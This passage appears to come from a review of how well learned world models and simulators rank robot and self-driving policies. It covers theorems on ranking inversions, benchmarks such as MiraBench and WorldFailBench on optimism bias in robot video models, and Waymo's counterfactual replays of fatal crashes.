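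Their main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and all others with nearly the same action probabilities. Every model then has an inversion, with two exceptions. One is the trivial case, in which all the policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. The other is an equivalent model, which may get the values wrong but ranks all the policies correctly.

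The proof depends on small changes to a policy. Suppose a robot's policy has two settings, p and q. p is how often the robot grips a mug by the handle when the handle is free, and q is how often it turns the mug round first when the handle is blocked. The table shows how the success rate changes near the current policy.

| Change to the policy | Effect in reality | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
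| Raise p by 0.1 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Raise q by 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Raise p by 0.1 and lower q by 0.2 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The model correctly predicts that raising either setting helps, but it gets the trade-off between them wrong. The third change is therefore an inversion, because it improves the policy in reality but makes it worse in simulation.

A trade-off like this exists whenever the gradients of J and Ĵ, the directions in which each value rises fastest, differ. To avoid inversions, the two gradients would have to point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and how such a function behaves in one small region determines how it behaves everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this property to show that if the gradients match throughout the open subset, the model ranks every pair of policies correctly.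 The model is then equivalent to reality, a case the theorem excludes.

The theorem also implies that inversions occur among near-optimal policies. However small a margin we set below the best value, a policy better than the cut-off stays better than it after any small enough change. The set of policies within the margin therefore contains an open subset, so the theorem still applies. The same holds for policies that choose one action almost all the time.

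Choosing the wrong policy may still do little harm. If the real values of all the policies are within 0.01 of the best, the wrong choice loses at most 0.01. A gap of 0.01 in the simulator doesn't guarantee this, because the real values may be much further apart. The simulator's values are usually the only ones available before anybody tries the policies.

The theorem does not cover a short list of fixed options, such as braking or swerving. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies. One earns the full reward in every state, one earns it in only some states, and one earns nothing. Every model ranks the three correctly because their order does not depend on how the states follow one another. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general rule for which finite lists every model will rank correctly.

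### How far ahead a ranking is safe

Small inversions may do no harm, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model is free of large ones. They count an inversion only if one policy is better by more than a tolerance ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. The model's errors on the two policies must total at least the sum of these two leads, which is more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit on the error is no more than ε, an inversion of this size is impossible.

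Solving for the horizon at which that limit equals ε gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the model's worst error on any single step, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √(0 + 4/0.01) = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. If we cut the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the square root is 200 and H is 101, so the model is safe for only about nine times as many steps. The table gives the horizon in whole steps for other values.

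| Worst error per step (δ) | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 321 |

The horizon grows slowly partly because the tolerance is fixed. An inversion of 1 is serious when a policy can earn at most 11, but minor when it can earn 1,000. If we instead tolerate inversions of up to a tenth of the maximum value, the same limit on the error gives a horizon of 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. How much a hundredfold reduction in δ helps therefore depends on whether a loss of fixed size matters as much in a long task as in a short one.

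The formula guarantees safety up to H, but longer horizons are not necessarily unsafe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the inversions it allows with those in four pairs of models of a three-state task, at a horizon of 10 steps. Two pairs had no inversion, although the formula allowed inversions of up to 7.83 and 5.58. The third pair had a larger error than the fourth (δ was 0.81 rather than 0.64), but its largest inversion was 0.66, compared with 4.35 in the fourth. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to whether it ranks policies wrongly.

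The results also assume a finite number of states and actions, and they require the worst error over all of them. Nobody can measure that error for a video model, because doing so would require the true distribution of next frames for every possible scene and action, including untried actions. Total variation is too strict for images. If the real next frame is certain and the model always draws the mug one pixel too far to the left, the model puts all of its probability on the wrong frame, so δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then two steps, although the prediction is nearly perfect.

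The inevitability theorem proves only that an inversion exists. It does not estimate how many pairs of policies a model ranks wrongly or how serious the mistakes are, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that small, rare inversions are unlikely to be dangerous. Finding out how often inversions occur requires measurement, for example by running the same robot policies in a world model and in reality.

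### Why a low average error is not enough

A model's average error on recorded data depends mostly on the cases that appear most often. Suppose the robot gripped the handle in 99% of its recorded attempts and the rim in 1%. As before, the handle actually succeeds 60% of the time and the rim 70%. A model that predicts exactly 60% for the handle and 50% for the rim ranks the grips in the wrong order, yet its average error is only 1% × 20 = 0.2 percentage points. A second model that rates both grips 20 points too low ranks them correctly, even though its average error is 100 times as large.

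*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for errors averaged over the data. This version adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The term can be large in a counterfactual replay, because the alternative may be something agents rarely do.

More data on the neglected action would help, and a different training method might too. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from the simulator's training objective, because Lobel and Parr's result rules out a better general bound. It proposes a minimax objective, which targets the worst case instead of the average.

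As with Laudy's bound, a simulated lead shows which option is better if it is more than twice the largest error on any option, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a matching rule for the true lead. In the two-grip example, the largest error is 20 points, so the handle's simulated lead of 10 points is too small to show that it is better; the lead would have to exceed 40. Anyone who mistook the average error of 0.2 points for the largest would think any lead above 0.4 points was enough, and would confidently choose the handle.

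## How well do learned world models predict robot trials?

Researchers measure how often a world model ranks robot policies wrongly by running the same policies on a robot and in the model, then comparing the results. Robot makers would like the model to replace most of the real trials because real trials take so long. According to *1X World Model* (2025), a report by the humanoid robot maker 1X, one round of training can produce dozens of versions of a policy, and each needs hundreds or thousands of trials, which can take weeks.

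World models have ranked policies fairly well, a task that depends on averages over many trials. They have done much worse at predicting which of two actions from the same starting point would fail, which is closer to replay.

### From a camera frame to a success rate

A simulated trial usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers take the first frame from the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
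2. The policy receives both and outputs its next actions, for example one second of arm movements.
3. The world model generates the video that should follow from those actions.
4. The policy receives the generated frames as if they came from the cameras and chooses its next actions. This continues until the time runs out.
5. A person, or a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

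The share of successes over many starting frames is the policy's predicted success rate.

The policy reacts to generated images, so an error in the video can change its next action. If the model draws a banana two centimetres too far to the left, the gripper goes there. When researchers test the effect of changing a single action, they often fix the whole action sequence in advance so that only the model's response can be wrong.

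### Two measures of agreement

Most studies report the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates. If policy i has real rate xᵢ and predicted rate yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

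The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. Each policy's score is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these scores over all policies, so it gives more weight to misordered pairs whose real success rates are further apart.

Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of trials. The table shows three simulators.

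| | A | B | C | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80% | 60% | 50% | | |
| Simulator X | 40% | 30% | 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator Y | 85% | 50% | 52% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Simulator Z | 90% | 89% | 10% | 0.76 | 0 |

Y ranks C ahead of B, although B is really better by 0.10. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, which averages 0.07. Y still has a high correlation because it correctly places A far ahead of the other two. Z has a lower correlation but ranks all three policies correctly.

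Neither measure shows that X halves every success rate. The halving doesn't matter for choosing the best policy, but it does for deciding whether that policy is good enough to use. The MMRV can also be low because the policies are about equally good. If the real rates are 50%, 51% and 52%, the MMRV can't exceed 0.02 even if the simulator reverses the order.

### Policy rankings on real robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which also built the policies and the simulator. The simulator is a world model based on Veo 2, a video generator that normally works from text. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it responds to commanded arm positions and generates four camera views together.

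They first tested eight checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) on five tasks in familiar scenes. One task was to put a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the positions of the objects and the wording of the instructions, some of which had spelling mistakes or were in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated trial lasted 8 seconds, and people scored the videos.

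The predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones and ranked the checkpoints well, but they were lower than the real rates. This may be partly because the generated video often goes wrong when the gripper touches something small. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Developers can correct a constant offset, but they would need a small number of real trials to measure it.

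The ranking from real trials is also only an estimate. With one trial for each of the 80 combinations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so real trials may misrank two checkpoints that differ by only five points.

Choromanski and colleagues then altered the scenes in four ways. They changed the background with a coloured cloth, added a small soft toy, added a large soft toy, or asked the robot to handle an object absent from the policy's training. They used an image editor to make each change in the overhead photograph and another version of Veo to generate the other three camera views. They then built matching real scenes and ran five of the checkpoints in them.

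For the checkpoint that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though both were calculated from only a handful of conditions. The simulator also ranked the five checkpoints well when the background changed or a toy was present. Their ranking was harder to predict with unfamiliar objects because all five did badly.

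The videos also showed why the best checkpoint failed. It often preferred familiar objects, for example reaching for a banana when told to put a pink brush in the bowl. In other scenes, the simulator predicted dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Choromanski and colleagues set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Such a simulator can therefore find real hazards, but these examples don't measure how many it would miss.

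Choromanski and colleagues validated only short rollouts, and they regard consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

1X also compared results in its world model with results on real robots. In one task, a robot picks up an object and drops it through an opening. In the real trials, operators ran the robot for ten minutes at a time without knowing which policy it was using. Successes and frequent attempts raised the score, and it fell whenever somebody had to reset the scene. A checkpoint that did clearly better in the world model usually also did better in reality, although the size of the lead could differ.

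Comparisons became more reliable when 1X combined results from several checkpoints. For example, it tested two ways of choosing actions from a policy's output, using four policy architectures. The difference at any one checkpoint was small, but the same method scored higher in the world model across all four experiments, and it generally did better in real trials too.

### Other simulators and recorded episodes as the reference

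Some studies compare a world model with a conventional simulator, in which programmers wrote the physics. This costs less than running robot trials, but even perfect agreement shows only that the world model can reproduce the simulator's results.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) compares results for policies run in its world model, WorldGym, with results for the same policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. GPT-4o scored the generated videos. The world model preserved the ranking of the policies, but it underrated actions from the policy that had supplied some of its training data and overrated unfamiliar actions, which a replay often has to test.

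Quevedo and colleagues fed the model action sequences recorded on real robots and compared the generated videos with the original recordings. The arm generally moved as it had in reality, but the model had more trouble with how objects responded. A replay depends on both, because even if the arm follows its path perfectly, the predicted outcome is wrong if a mug sticks to a gripper that missed it.

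Zhang, Tang and colleagues list WorldEval and dWorldEval as further systems that compare policies in generated video. Their benchmark, discussed below, tests whether such systems also reproduce the details of failures accurately.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMBench, a benchmark with 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight robot tasks. About half come from people operating the robot and half from policies. The paper also analyzes 324,000 simulated rollouts from entries by more than 100 teams in a public competition. Each rollout is a segment of a longer episode. A complete episode joins about 20 to 30 segments, so the rollouts make up roughly 10,800 to 16,200 episodes.

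People compared each complete generated episode with the real recording and scored it from 0 to 3. An episode with the right outcome scored 3 if the video was good and 2 if it wasn't. An episode with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video otherwise looked stable and 0 if it didn't.

Ma and colleagues then tested which automatic measures of video quality predict these scores. Visual fidelity measures as a group had a correlation of 0.78 with the scores, and geometry measures had 0.71. These are not correlations between simulated and real success rates. Part of each correlation also comes from the scoring scale itself, since better-looking video earns a higher score even when the outcome is the same.

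Steady backgrounds and steady surface textures both correlated negatively with the score (−0.45 and −0.42). A model can do perfectly on both measures by generating a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions.

How a model receives the actions also matters. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the recorded path, on a scale where higher is better. A model without action input scored 0.16. A model that received the actions through cross-attention, a common way to supply text to a video generator, also scored 0.16. Drawing the commanded arm positions as an image aligned with the video raised the score to 0.35.

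They also measured video quality over 40 seconds. For one general video model, PSNR, a logarithmic measure of how closely the generated pixels match the recorded ones, fell from 14.1 to 6.9 decibels. For a model with a memory of earlier frames, including the first, it fell only from 19.8 to 17.4, but a separate measure of how unrealistic the frames looked tripled. An 8-second test is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would handle a task five times as long.

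The scorer can be wrong too. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to replace the human scorers and tested it on more than 5,000 videos. Its score matched the human score in 87.8% of cases and was within one point in 99.2%. But a one-point disagreement can be serious, because changing a score from 1 to 2 changes the outcome from wrong to right.

### Can the model tell a failing action from a successful one?

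Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a world model that uses them is trained on few failures. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism bias as the probability that the generated video shows success when the same actions would fail in reality.

Yang and colleagues took successful action sequences and altered them in six ways without changing the starting scene. For example, the gripper might hold an object too loosely, let go too early or overshoot it. They tested 12 model configurations. One version of DreamDojo, a robot world model with 14 billion parameters, showed a failure in only 12.8% of the cases where the researchers expected one.

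The general video generator Wan 2.1 had the best result, 87.2%. But it received the altered action as a written description, which can reveal the failure in a way that a list of motor commands does not, so its score is hard to compare with DreamDojo's.

More training on robot demonstrations made the bias worse in a smaller version of DreamDojo. Under normal actions, the share of tasks it showed being completed rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of expected failures it showed fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Some of that drop may come from the original model's weakness, since a model that rarely shows success under any actions will also show few false successes.

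Yang and colleagues assumed that their altered actions would fail and did not execute them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of alteration at several strengths and ran the altered sequences in LIBERO. In their test set, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Many of those alterations may have been milder than Yang and colleagues', but the count shows why an altered action needs to be executed before it is labeled a failure.

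These executed alternatives are the closest test of replay in this literature. Each one starts from the same scene as a successful demonstration, keeps its actions up to a chosen moment, then changes the movement. Because LIBERO is software, Xu and colleagues could restart it from the same state and observe the results of the altered actions. They then tested whether the world model could distinguish the failures from the successes.

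The main measure in these tests is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The released model for LIBERO scored 0.497 on LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and rated 79% of the failures as successes. A related model scored 0.634 in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks.

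Ordinary training may leave a model unable to tell the actions apart. Suppose the recordings contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then for any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, the model h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits every recording equally well. For example, if a robot always took the red mug by the handle and the blue mug by the rim, a model could learn which mugs end up on the shelf without learning anything about grips. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a trained network must ignore the action, since it may learn about actions from similar situations, but such data would not correct a network that did.

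### Repairing the model with executed alternatives

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on altered sequences from LIBERO-Goal, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of extra training on the original data. The table compares the control with the repaired model. The other three groups of tasks test whether the repair transfers, because the repaired model saw no altered sequences from them.

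| Tasks | Failures rated as successes | AUROC | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

On LIBERO-Goal the repaired model became much better at telling failures from successes, though it also gave more false alarms. The fall to 30% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. The test was also fairly close to the training data, since it used the same kinds of alteration and only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training set.

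A low optimism figure can mislead, as the results on LIBERO-10 show. Both models rated only 3% of its failures as successes, but they predicted failure for almost everything, including 99% of its successes. Xu and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by labelling every altered sequence in the training data as a failure, including those that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it separated successes from failures less well than the properly repaired model.

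How well a model distinguishes successful actions from failing ones seems to depend on the kind of failure in its training data. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered sequences that had failed and another on 140 ordinary failures by a policy. On average, the first model rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, and the second rated them 0.014 higher. Altered sequences show the model two outcomes from the same start, which ordinary failures usually don't. However, the test failures were also altered sequences, so the comparison favoured the first model.

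1X, by contrast, found deliberate failures less useful than failures by policies running on their own. Without failures in its training data, 1X's model would shift objects into easier positions or let the gripper grasp things that were out of reach. When people steered the robot into failing on purpose, the failures were too obvious to teach the model about subtler ones. Xu and colleagues' alterations may avoid this problem because they start from a real success and can be small, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

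Xu and colleagues ran small hardware tests in which a Franka robot arm picked up a cup and put it down. They trained another world model on 90 failed and 24 successful altered attempts, along with 31 ordinary successes. In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, they checked whether the last predicted image was closer to a recording of success or of failure. The control model's prediction was closer to success for 27 of the 30 failures, and the repaired model's for 10.

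Three people who didn't know which model had made each video also judged the videos of the first 15 failures. They saw a success in 8 videos from a model that had trained only on successes in that scene, and in none from the repaired model. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated how often both models wrongly predicted success. It also needs recordings of a success and a failure from the same start, so it can't be used for an action that nobody has executed. Using the cup to repair the model did not clearly help when the robot picked up a cube.

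Better prediction of failures also didn't make the robot better at its tasks. In RoboCasa, the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions. Training on altered grasps raised its AUROC from 0.634 to 0.674, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training restored most of the lost performance. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repair improves the ranking of policies.

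### Plausible failures and correct failures

Executing thousands of altered actions is expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, avoid this by training their world model with human judgements of generated video. They altered recorded movements, generated a video of each, and asked people to mark visible defects, such as an object that rises with the gripper after a missed grasp. They then trained a vision-language model to predict these marks and used its scores as a reward for training the world model.

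On 160 altered movements from 54 tasks, 6.3% of DreamTrue's videos had a defective interaction, compared with 48.1% for the same model before this training. The best competing model had defects in 7.5%, only two more videos than DreamTrue.

No robot executed the 160 movements, so the test shows whether the videos were plausible, not whether they matched what would have happened. If a gripper closes near the edge of a cup, it may hold the cup or lose it, and a video of either outcome can be free of defects. People can rule out impossible outcomes, but they often can't tell which of two possible outcomes would really have followed, and a replay needs to show that one.

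A world model can also correctly predict that a robot will fail but get the reason wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models and in a reference environment. Suppose a robot drops a cloth on its way to a basket, but the world model shows it grasping the basket instead of the cloth. Both runs are failures, but a developer who trusted the simulation would try to fix the robot's choice of target rather than its grip.

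The benchmark uses 6,500 reference rollouts in the simulators LIBERO and RoboTwin and 400 on a real G1 humanoid, which swept up rubbish and collected clothes. In RoboTwin, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked the policies' success rates was poor at predicting where in the task each policy tended to fail.

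Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that make a policy much less successful. They then made the same changes in the world models. In RoboTwin, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. These world models would tend to understate the effect of a small change in a replay, like the learned weather models in which small differences grow too slowly. However, Zhang and colleagues ran this test only in simulators, not on the real robot.

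### Why a model can rank policies and misjudge single runs

The encouraging and discouraging results come from different comparisons, and only some involve a real robot.

| Study | What stood for the truth | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real two-armed robots | Success rates of policies |
| 1X | Real humanoid robots | Scores of policies and single outcomes |
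| Quevedo and colleagues | LIBERO, with recordings of real robots for video quality | Success rates of policies |
| Ma and colleagues | Recordings of real robots | Outcome and video quality of single episodes |
| Yang and colleagues | Failures assumed from the alteration | Single outcomes |
| Xu and colleagues | LIBERO and RoboCasa, with small tests on a real arm | Single outcomes |
| Li and colleagues (DreamTrue) | Human judgement of plausibility | Visible defects |
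| Zhang and colleagues (WorldFailBench) | LIBERO and RoboTwin, with two tasks on a real humanoid | Types, stages and conditions of failure |

1X's results show that a world model can be useful for comparing policies even if it often mispredicts single runs. On a task in which a robot moves objects between shelves, 1X's model predicted with 63% accuracy whether an attempt would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding training data from a second task raised accuracy to 71%. 1X calculates that a model with 70% accuracy picks the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points.

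For example, a model might correctly predict 70% of successes and 70% of failures, whichever policy is running. A policy with a true success rate of p would then have a predicted rate of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. A policy that succeeds 65% of the time gets a predicted rate of 56%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 50%. The errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 6 but leave the better policy ahead. The better policy scores higher about 73% of the time with 50 simulated rollouts per policy, about 90% with 230, and over 99% with 1,000.

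The same formula may help explain why some studies find that predicted success rates are too low while others find that they are too high. At 70% accuracy, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time gets a predicted rate of 62%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time gets 38%. Quevedo and colleagues' model underrated familiar actions and overrated unfamiliar ones but preserved the ranking, as we would expect if the unfamiliar actions failed more often.

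Overpredicting success makes it harder, but not impossible, to rank policies. If a model shows success for 90% of successful runs and 80% of failures, the 15-point gap between the policies shrinks to 1.5 points, and it takes about 1,800 rollouts per policy to pick the better one 90% of the time. If the model shows success equally often for both kinds of run, as the released LIBERO model nearly did, the gap disappears and more rollouts don't help. Such a model might still rank policies that differ in more obvious ways, such as when one reaches for the wrong object.

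This assumes that the model makes the same kinds of error for every policy. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of real trials and policy B in 50%, and the model correctly predicts 70% of each policy's successes. It wrongly predicts success for 30% of A's failures and 45% of B's, perhaps because A misses objects altogether while B grips them too loosely. The predicted success rates are then 54% for A and 57.5% for B. The model ranks B above A, and running more rollouts would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

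A single replay can't rely on an average over many scenes. Suppose half of the alternative actions in LIBERO-Goal would have succeeded. If the control model predicts success for one of them, the chance that that action would really have succeeded is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.80), or about 46%, which is no better than the 50% chance without a prediction. With the repaired model, the chance is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.30), or about 67%.

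Running the same replay a thousand times in the world model would not raise that figure much. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold, it will make the same error in nearly every run. Xu and colleagues found that it helped to execute other actions from the same start and train on the results. They could do this with a real robot because someone can put a cup back on the table and let the robot try again.

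## Can a crash or a medical treatment be replayed with one decision changed?

Investigators can't rerun a fatal crash or a course of medication from the same starting point, so they reconstruct it from records and change a decision in the reconstruction. They often can't tell how the other driver in a crash would have reacted, and they don't know how a patient would have fared without the drug. A randomised trial can still give a valid estimate of the drug's average effect, even if the simulator is poor.

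### Rebuilding a crash with a different driver

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested how Waymo's driving software would have handled crashes that killed people. The researchers worked at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Chandler, Arizona. They started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 and proceeded in five steps:

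1. An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle moved before the impact, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data recorders. The engineers didn't know that Waymo would use their work or what for.
2. The researchers loaded these movements into Waymo's simulator, which has a three-dimensional map of the site.
3. They replaced one of the human drivers with the software.
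4. They chose a starting point from which the software's car would meet the other vehicle at the same place and time if neither reacted. It was far enough back that the software couldn't yet detect the other vehicle.
5. They ran the simulation five times and kept the worst result. The other road user never braked or swerved, even if the real one had.

The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. In some of these they could replace either driver with the software, so there were 91 tests. The software replaced the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, in 52 tests and the responder in 39.

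The software avoided every crash as initiator and 32 of 39 as responder. Of the other seven, it made four less severe and left three unchanged, all of which involved another vehicle hitting it from behind. In one of the four milder crashes, the software's impact speed was 13 mph instead of the human's 39 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%.

The fourth step changes the question slightly. If the human was driving 20 mph above the limit, software that obeys the limit would have reached the junction later and perhaps met nobody. The researchers didn't want to count lucky timing as a success, so they moved the start to recreate the conflict. Their results therefore show how the software handles a very similar emergency, not what would have happened that day if it had been driving.

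The software's perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks. Human errors, such as running a red light or drifting out of a lane, caused these crashes, and the software avoided them by not making those errors. An attentive human would presumably have avoided most of them too. The sample also contains no crashes of the kind only software would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

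The responder results depend more on the details of the simulation. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering, so a small error in the reconstruction would probably not matter. It avoided some of the other 12 only narrowly. The outcome never changed between the five runs, but all five used the same reconstruction, so an error in it would affect them all. The simulation also omits most of the surrounding traffic, because the records seldom describe it. When the software brakes hard, the simulation may therefore be missing a car that would have hit it from behind.

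### When the other drivers have to react

Scanlon and colleagues assume that the other road user does not respond, and they call this conservative because real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash. The assumption is reasonable for testing whether the software can avoid a crash caused by someone else's mistake, but it works less well when the changed action creates a new conflict.

Waymo studied near misses on test drives in which a human operator took over from the software, to find out whether the software would have crashed without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company restarted the software in simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, Waymo also simulated that road user's response.

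For example, the operator might pull away from a junction where the software would have waited. In the recording, the car behind follows her through. In the replay, the software waits, but the car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the waiting car. A real driver would probably have stopped, but the recording can't show whether he would have stopped in time. Waymo has to predict his reaction with a model of human behaviour, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes such modelling as an active area of research.

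Log replay plays back the recorded movements of other road users, even when the automated car departs from the recording. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ReactSim-Bench* by giving the automated car a different but feasible path, such as a lane change or another turn, in 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. At least one vehicle collided with the automated car in 83% of the scenes. They had picked paths that would force others to react, so ordinary changes would cause fewer collisions. But we most need to know how other people would respond to the changes that force them to react.

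Some researchers still prefer log replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but recorded traffic for tests, because otherwise a planner's score would also depend on the accuracy of the traffic model. This makes the test repeatable, but it penalises the planner for collisions that real drivers would have prevented. *nuPlan-R* (2025) instead retests planners among learned driver models that react.

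### How closely simulated drivers match real ones

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a widely used test of traffic models. A model receives the first second or so of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users, according to *ECoSim* (2026). The scoring program checks how probable the real events were under the model. For example, if a car was really doing 30 mph, the model scores well on speed when many of the 32 versions have it doing about 30, and badly when nearly all of them have it stopping.

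The program repeats this for three groups of features: movement, interaction and position on the map (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). Interaction includes the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would collide if they kept moving as they were. A weighted average of the results gives a realism score between 0 and 1. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), a traffic simulator with hand-written rules scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, below the best learned models. Some developers now train models directly to improve this score. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses it as the reward.

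The score measures only how well a model reproduces what people did when the recorded car drove as it did. A counterfactual replay needs to predict how they would have responded if the car had driven differently. In the challenge, the traffic model also controls the automated car, so it can steer all the vehicles out of one another's way. Zhang and colleagues compared this set-up with one in which the automated car follows its own altered path. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the automated car and were at fault.

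| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded paths | Collisions when the model controls every vehicle | Collisions when the automated car takes another path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

Log replay has 0.983 such collisions per scene on the altered paths, more than any of the four models, so all four react. But SMART's collisions rise about elevenfold when it no longer controls the automated car. MTR strays further from the recordings than CTG but has less than a quarter as many collisions on the altered paths. A model that matches the recordings better may therefore be worse at predicting the effects of a changed action.

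Even this test cannot show that a reaction is correct. It rewards simulated drivers for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and moving in physically possible ways. A model in which every driver brakes instantly would score very well, although real drivers are sometimes slow or distracted.

The official score also leaves out some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the score favours those with long enough recordings, and adds rates of colliding and driving off the road for everything that moves.

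Programs that generate crashes can make simulated drivers too reckless rather than too cautious. In real crashes, drivers tend to brake harder as the collision approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that vehicles from two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A planner that crashes in such a scene might have avoided the crash if the other driver had behaved realistically.

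### Driving world models

The traffic models above predict only movements. A driving world model also generates what the car's cameras would see, so software that steers from images can drive in it. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into three types. In the first, only the camera's viewpoint changes and every vehicle follows a prescribed path. In the second, the automated car moves freely but the other vehicles still follow prescribed paths. In the third, the other vehicles respond to the automated car.

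Their own model belongs to the third type. They trained its simulated drivers to match recorded traffic in the time to collision when a driver starts to brake or accelerate, the peak acceleration, and the relative speed at the end. On 288 rare and difficult scenes, they report that this cut the divergence from recorded behaviour by 85%. However, a simulator can match these overall distributions without correctly predicting how each driver would react. If one driver in ten brakes hard in the recordings, one in ten may also brake hard in the simulation, but not the same drivers.

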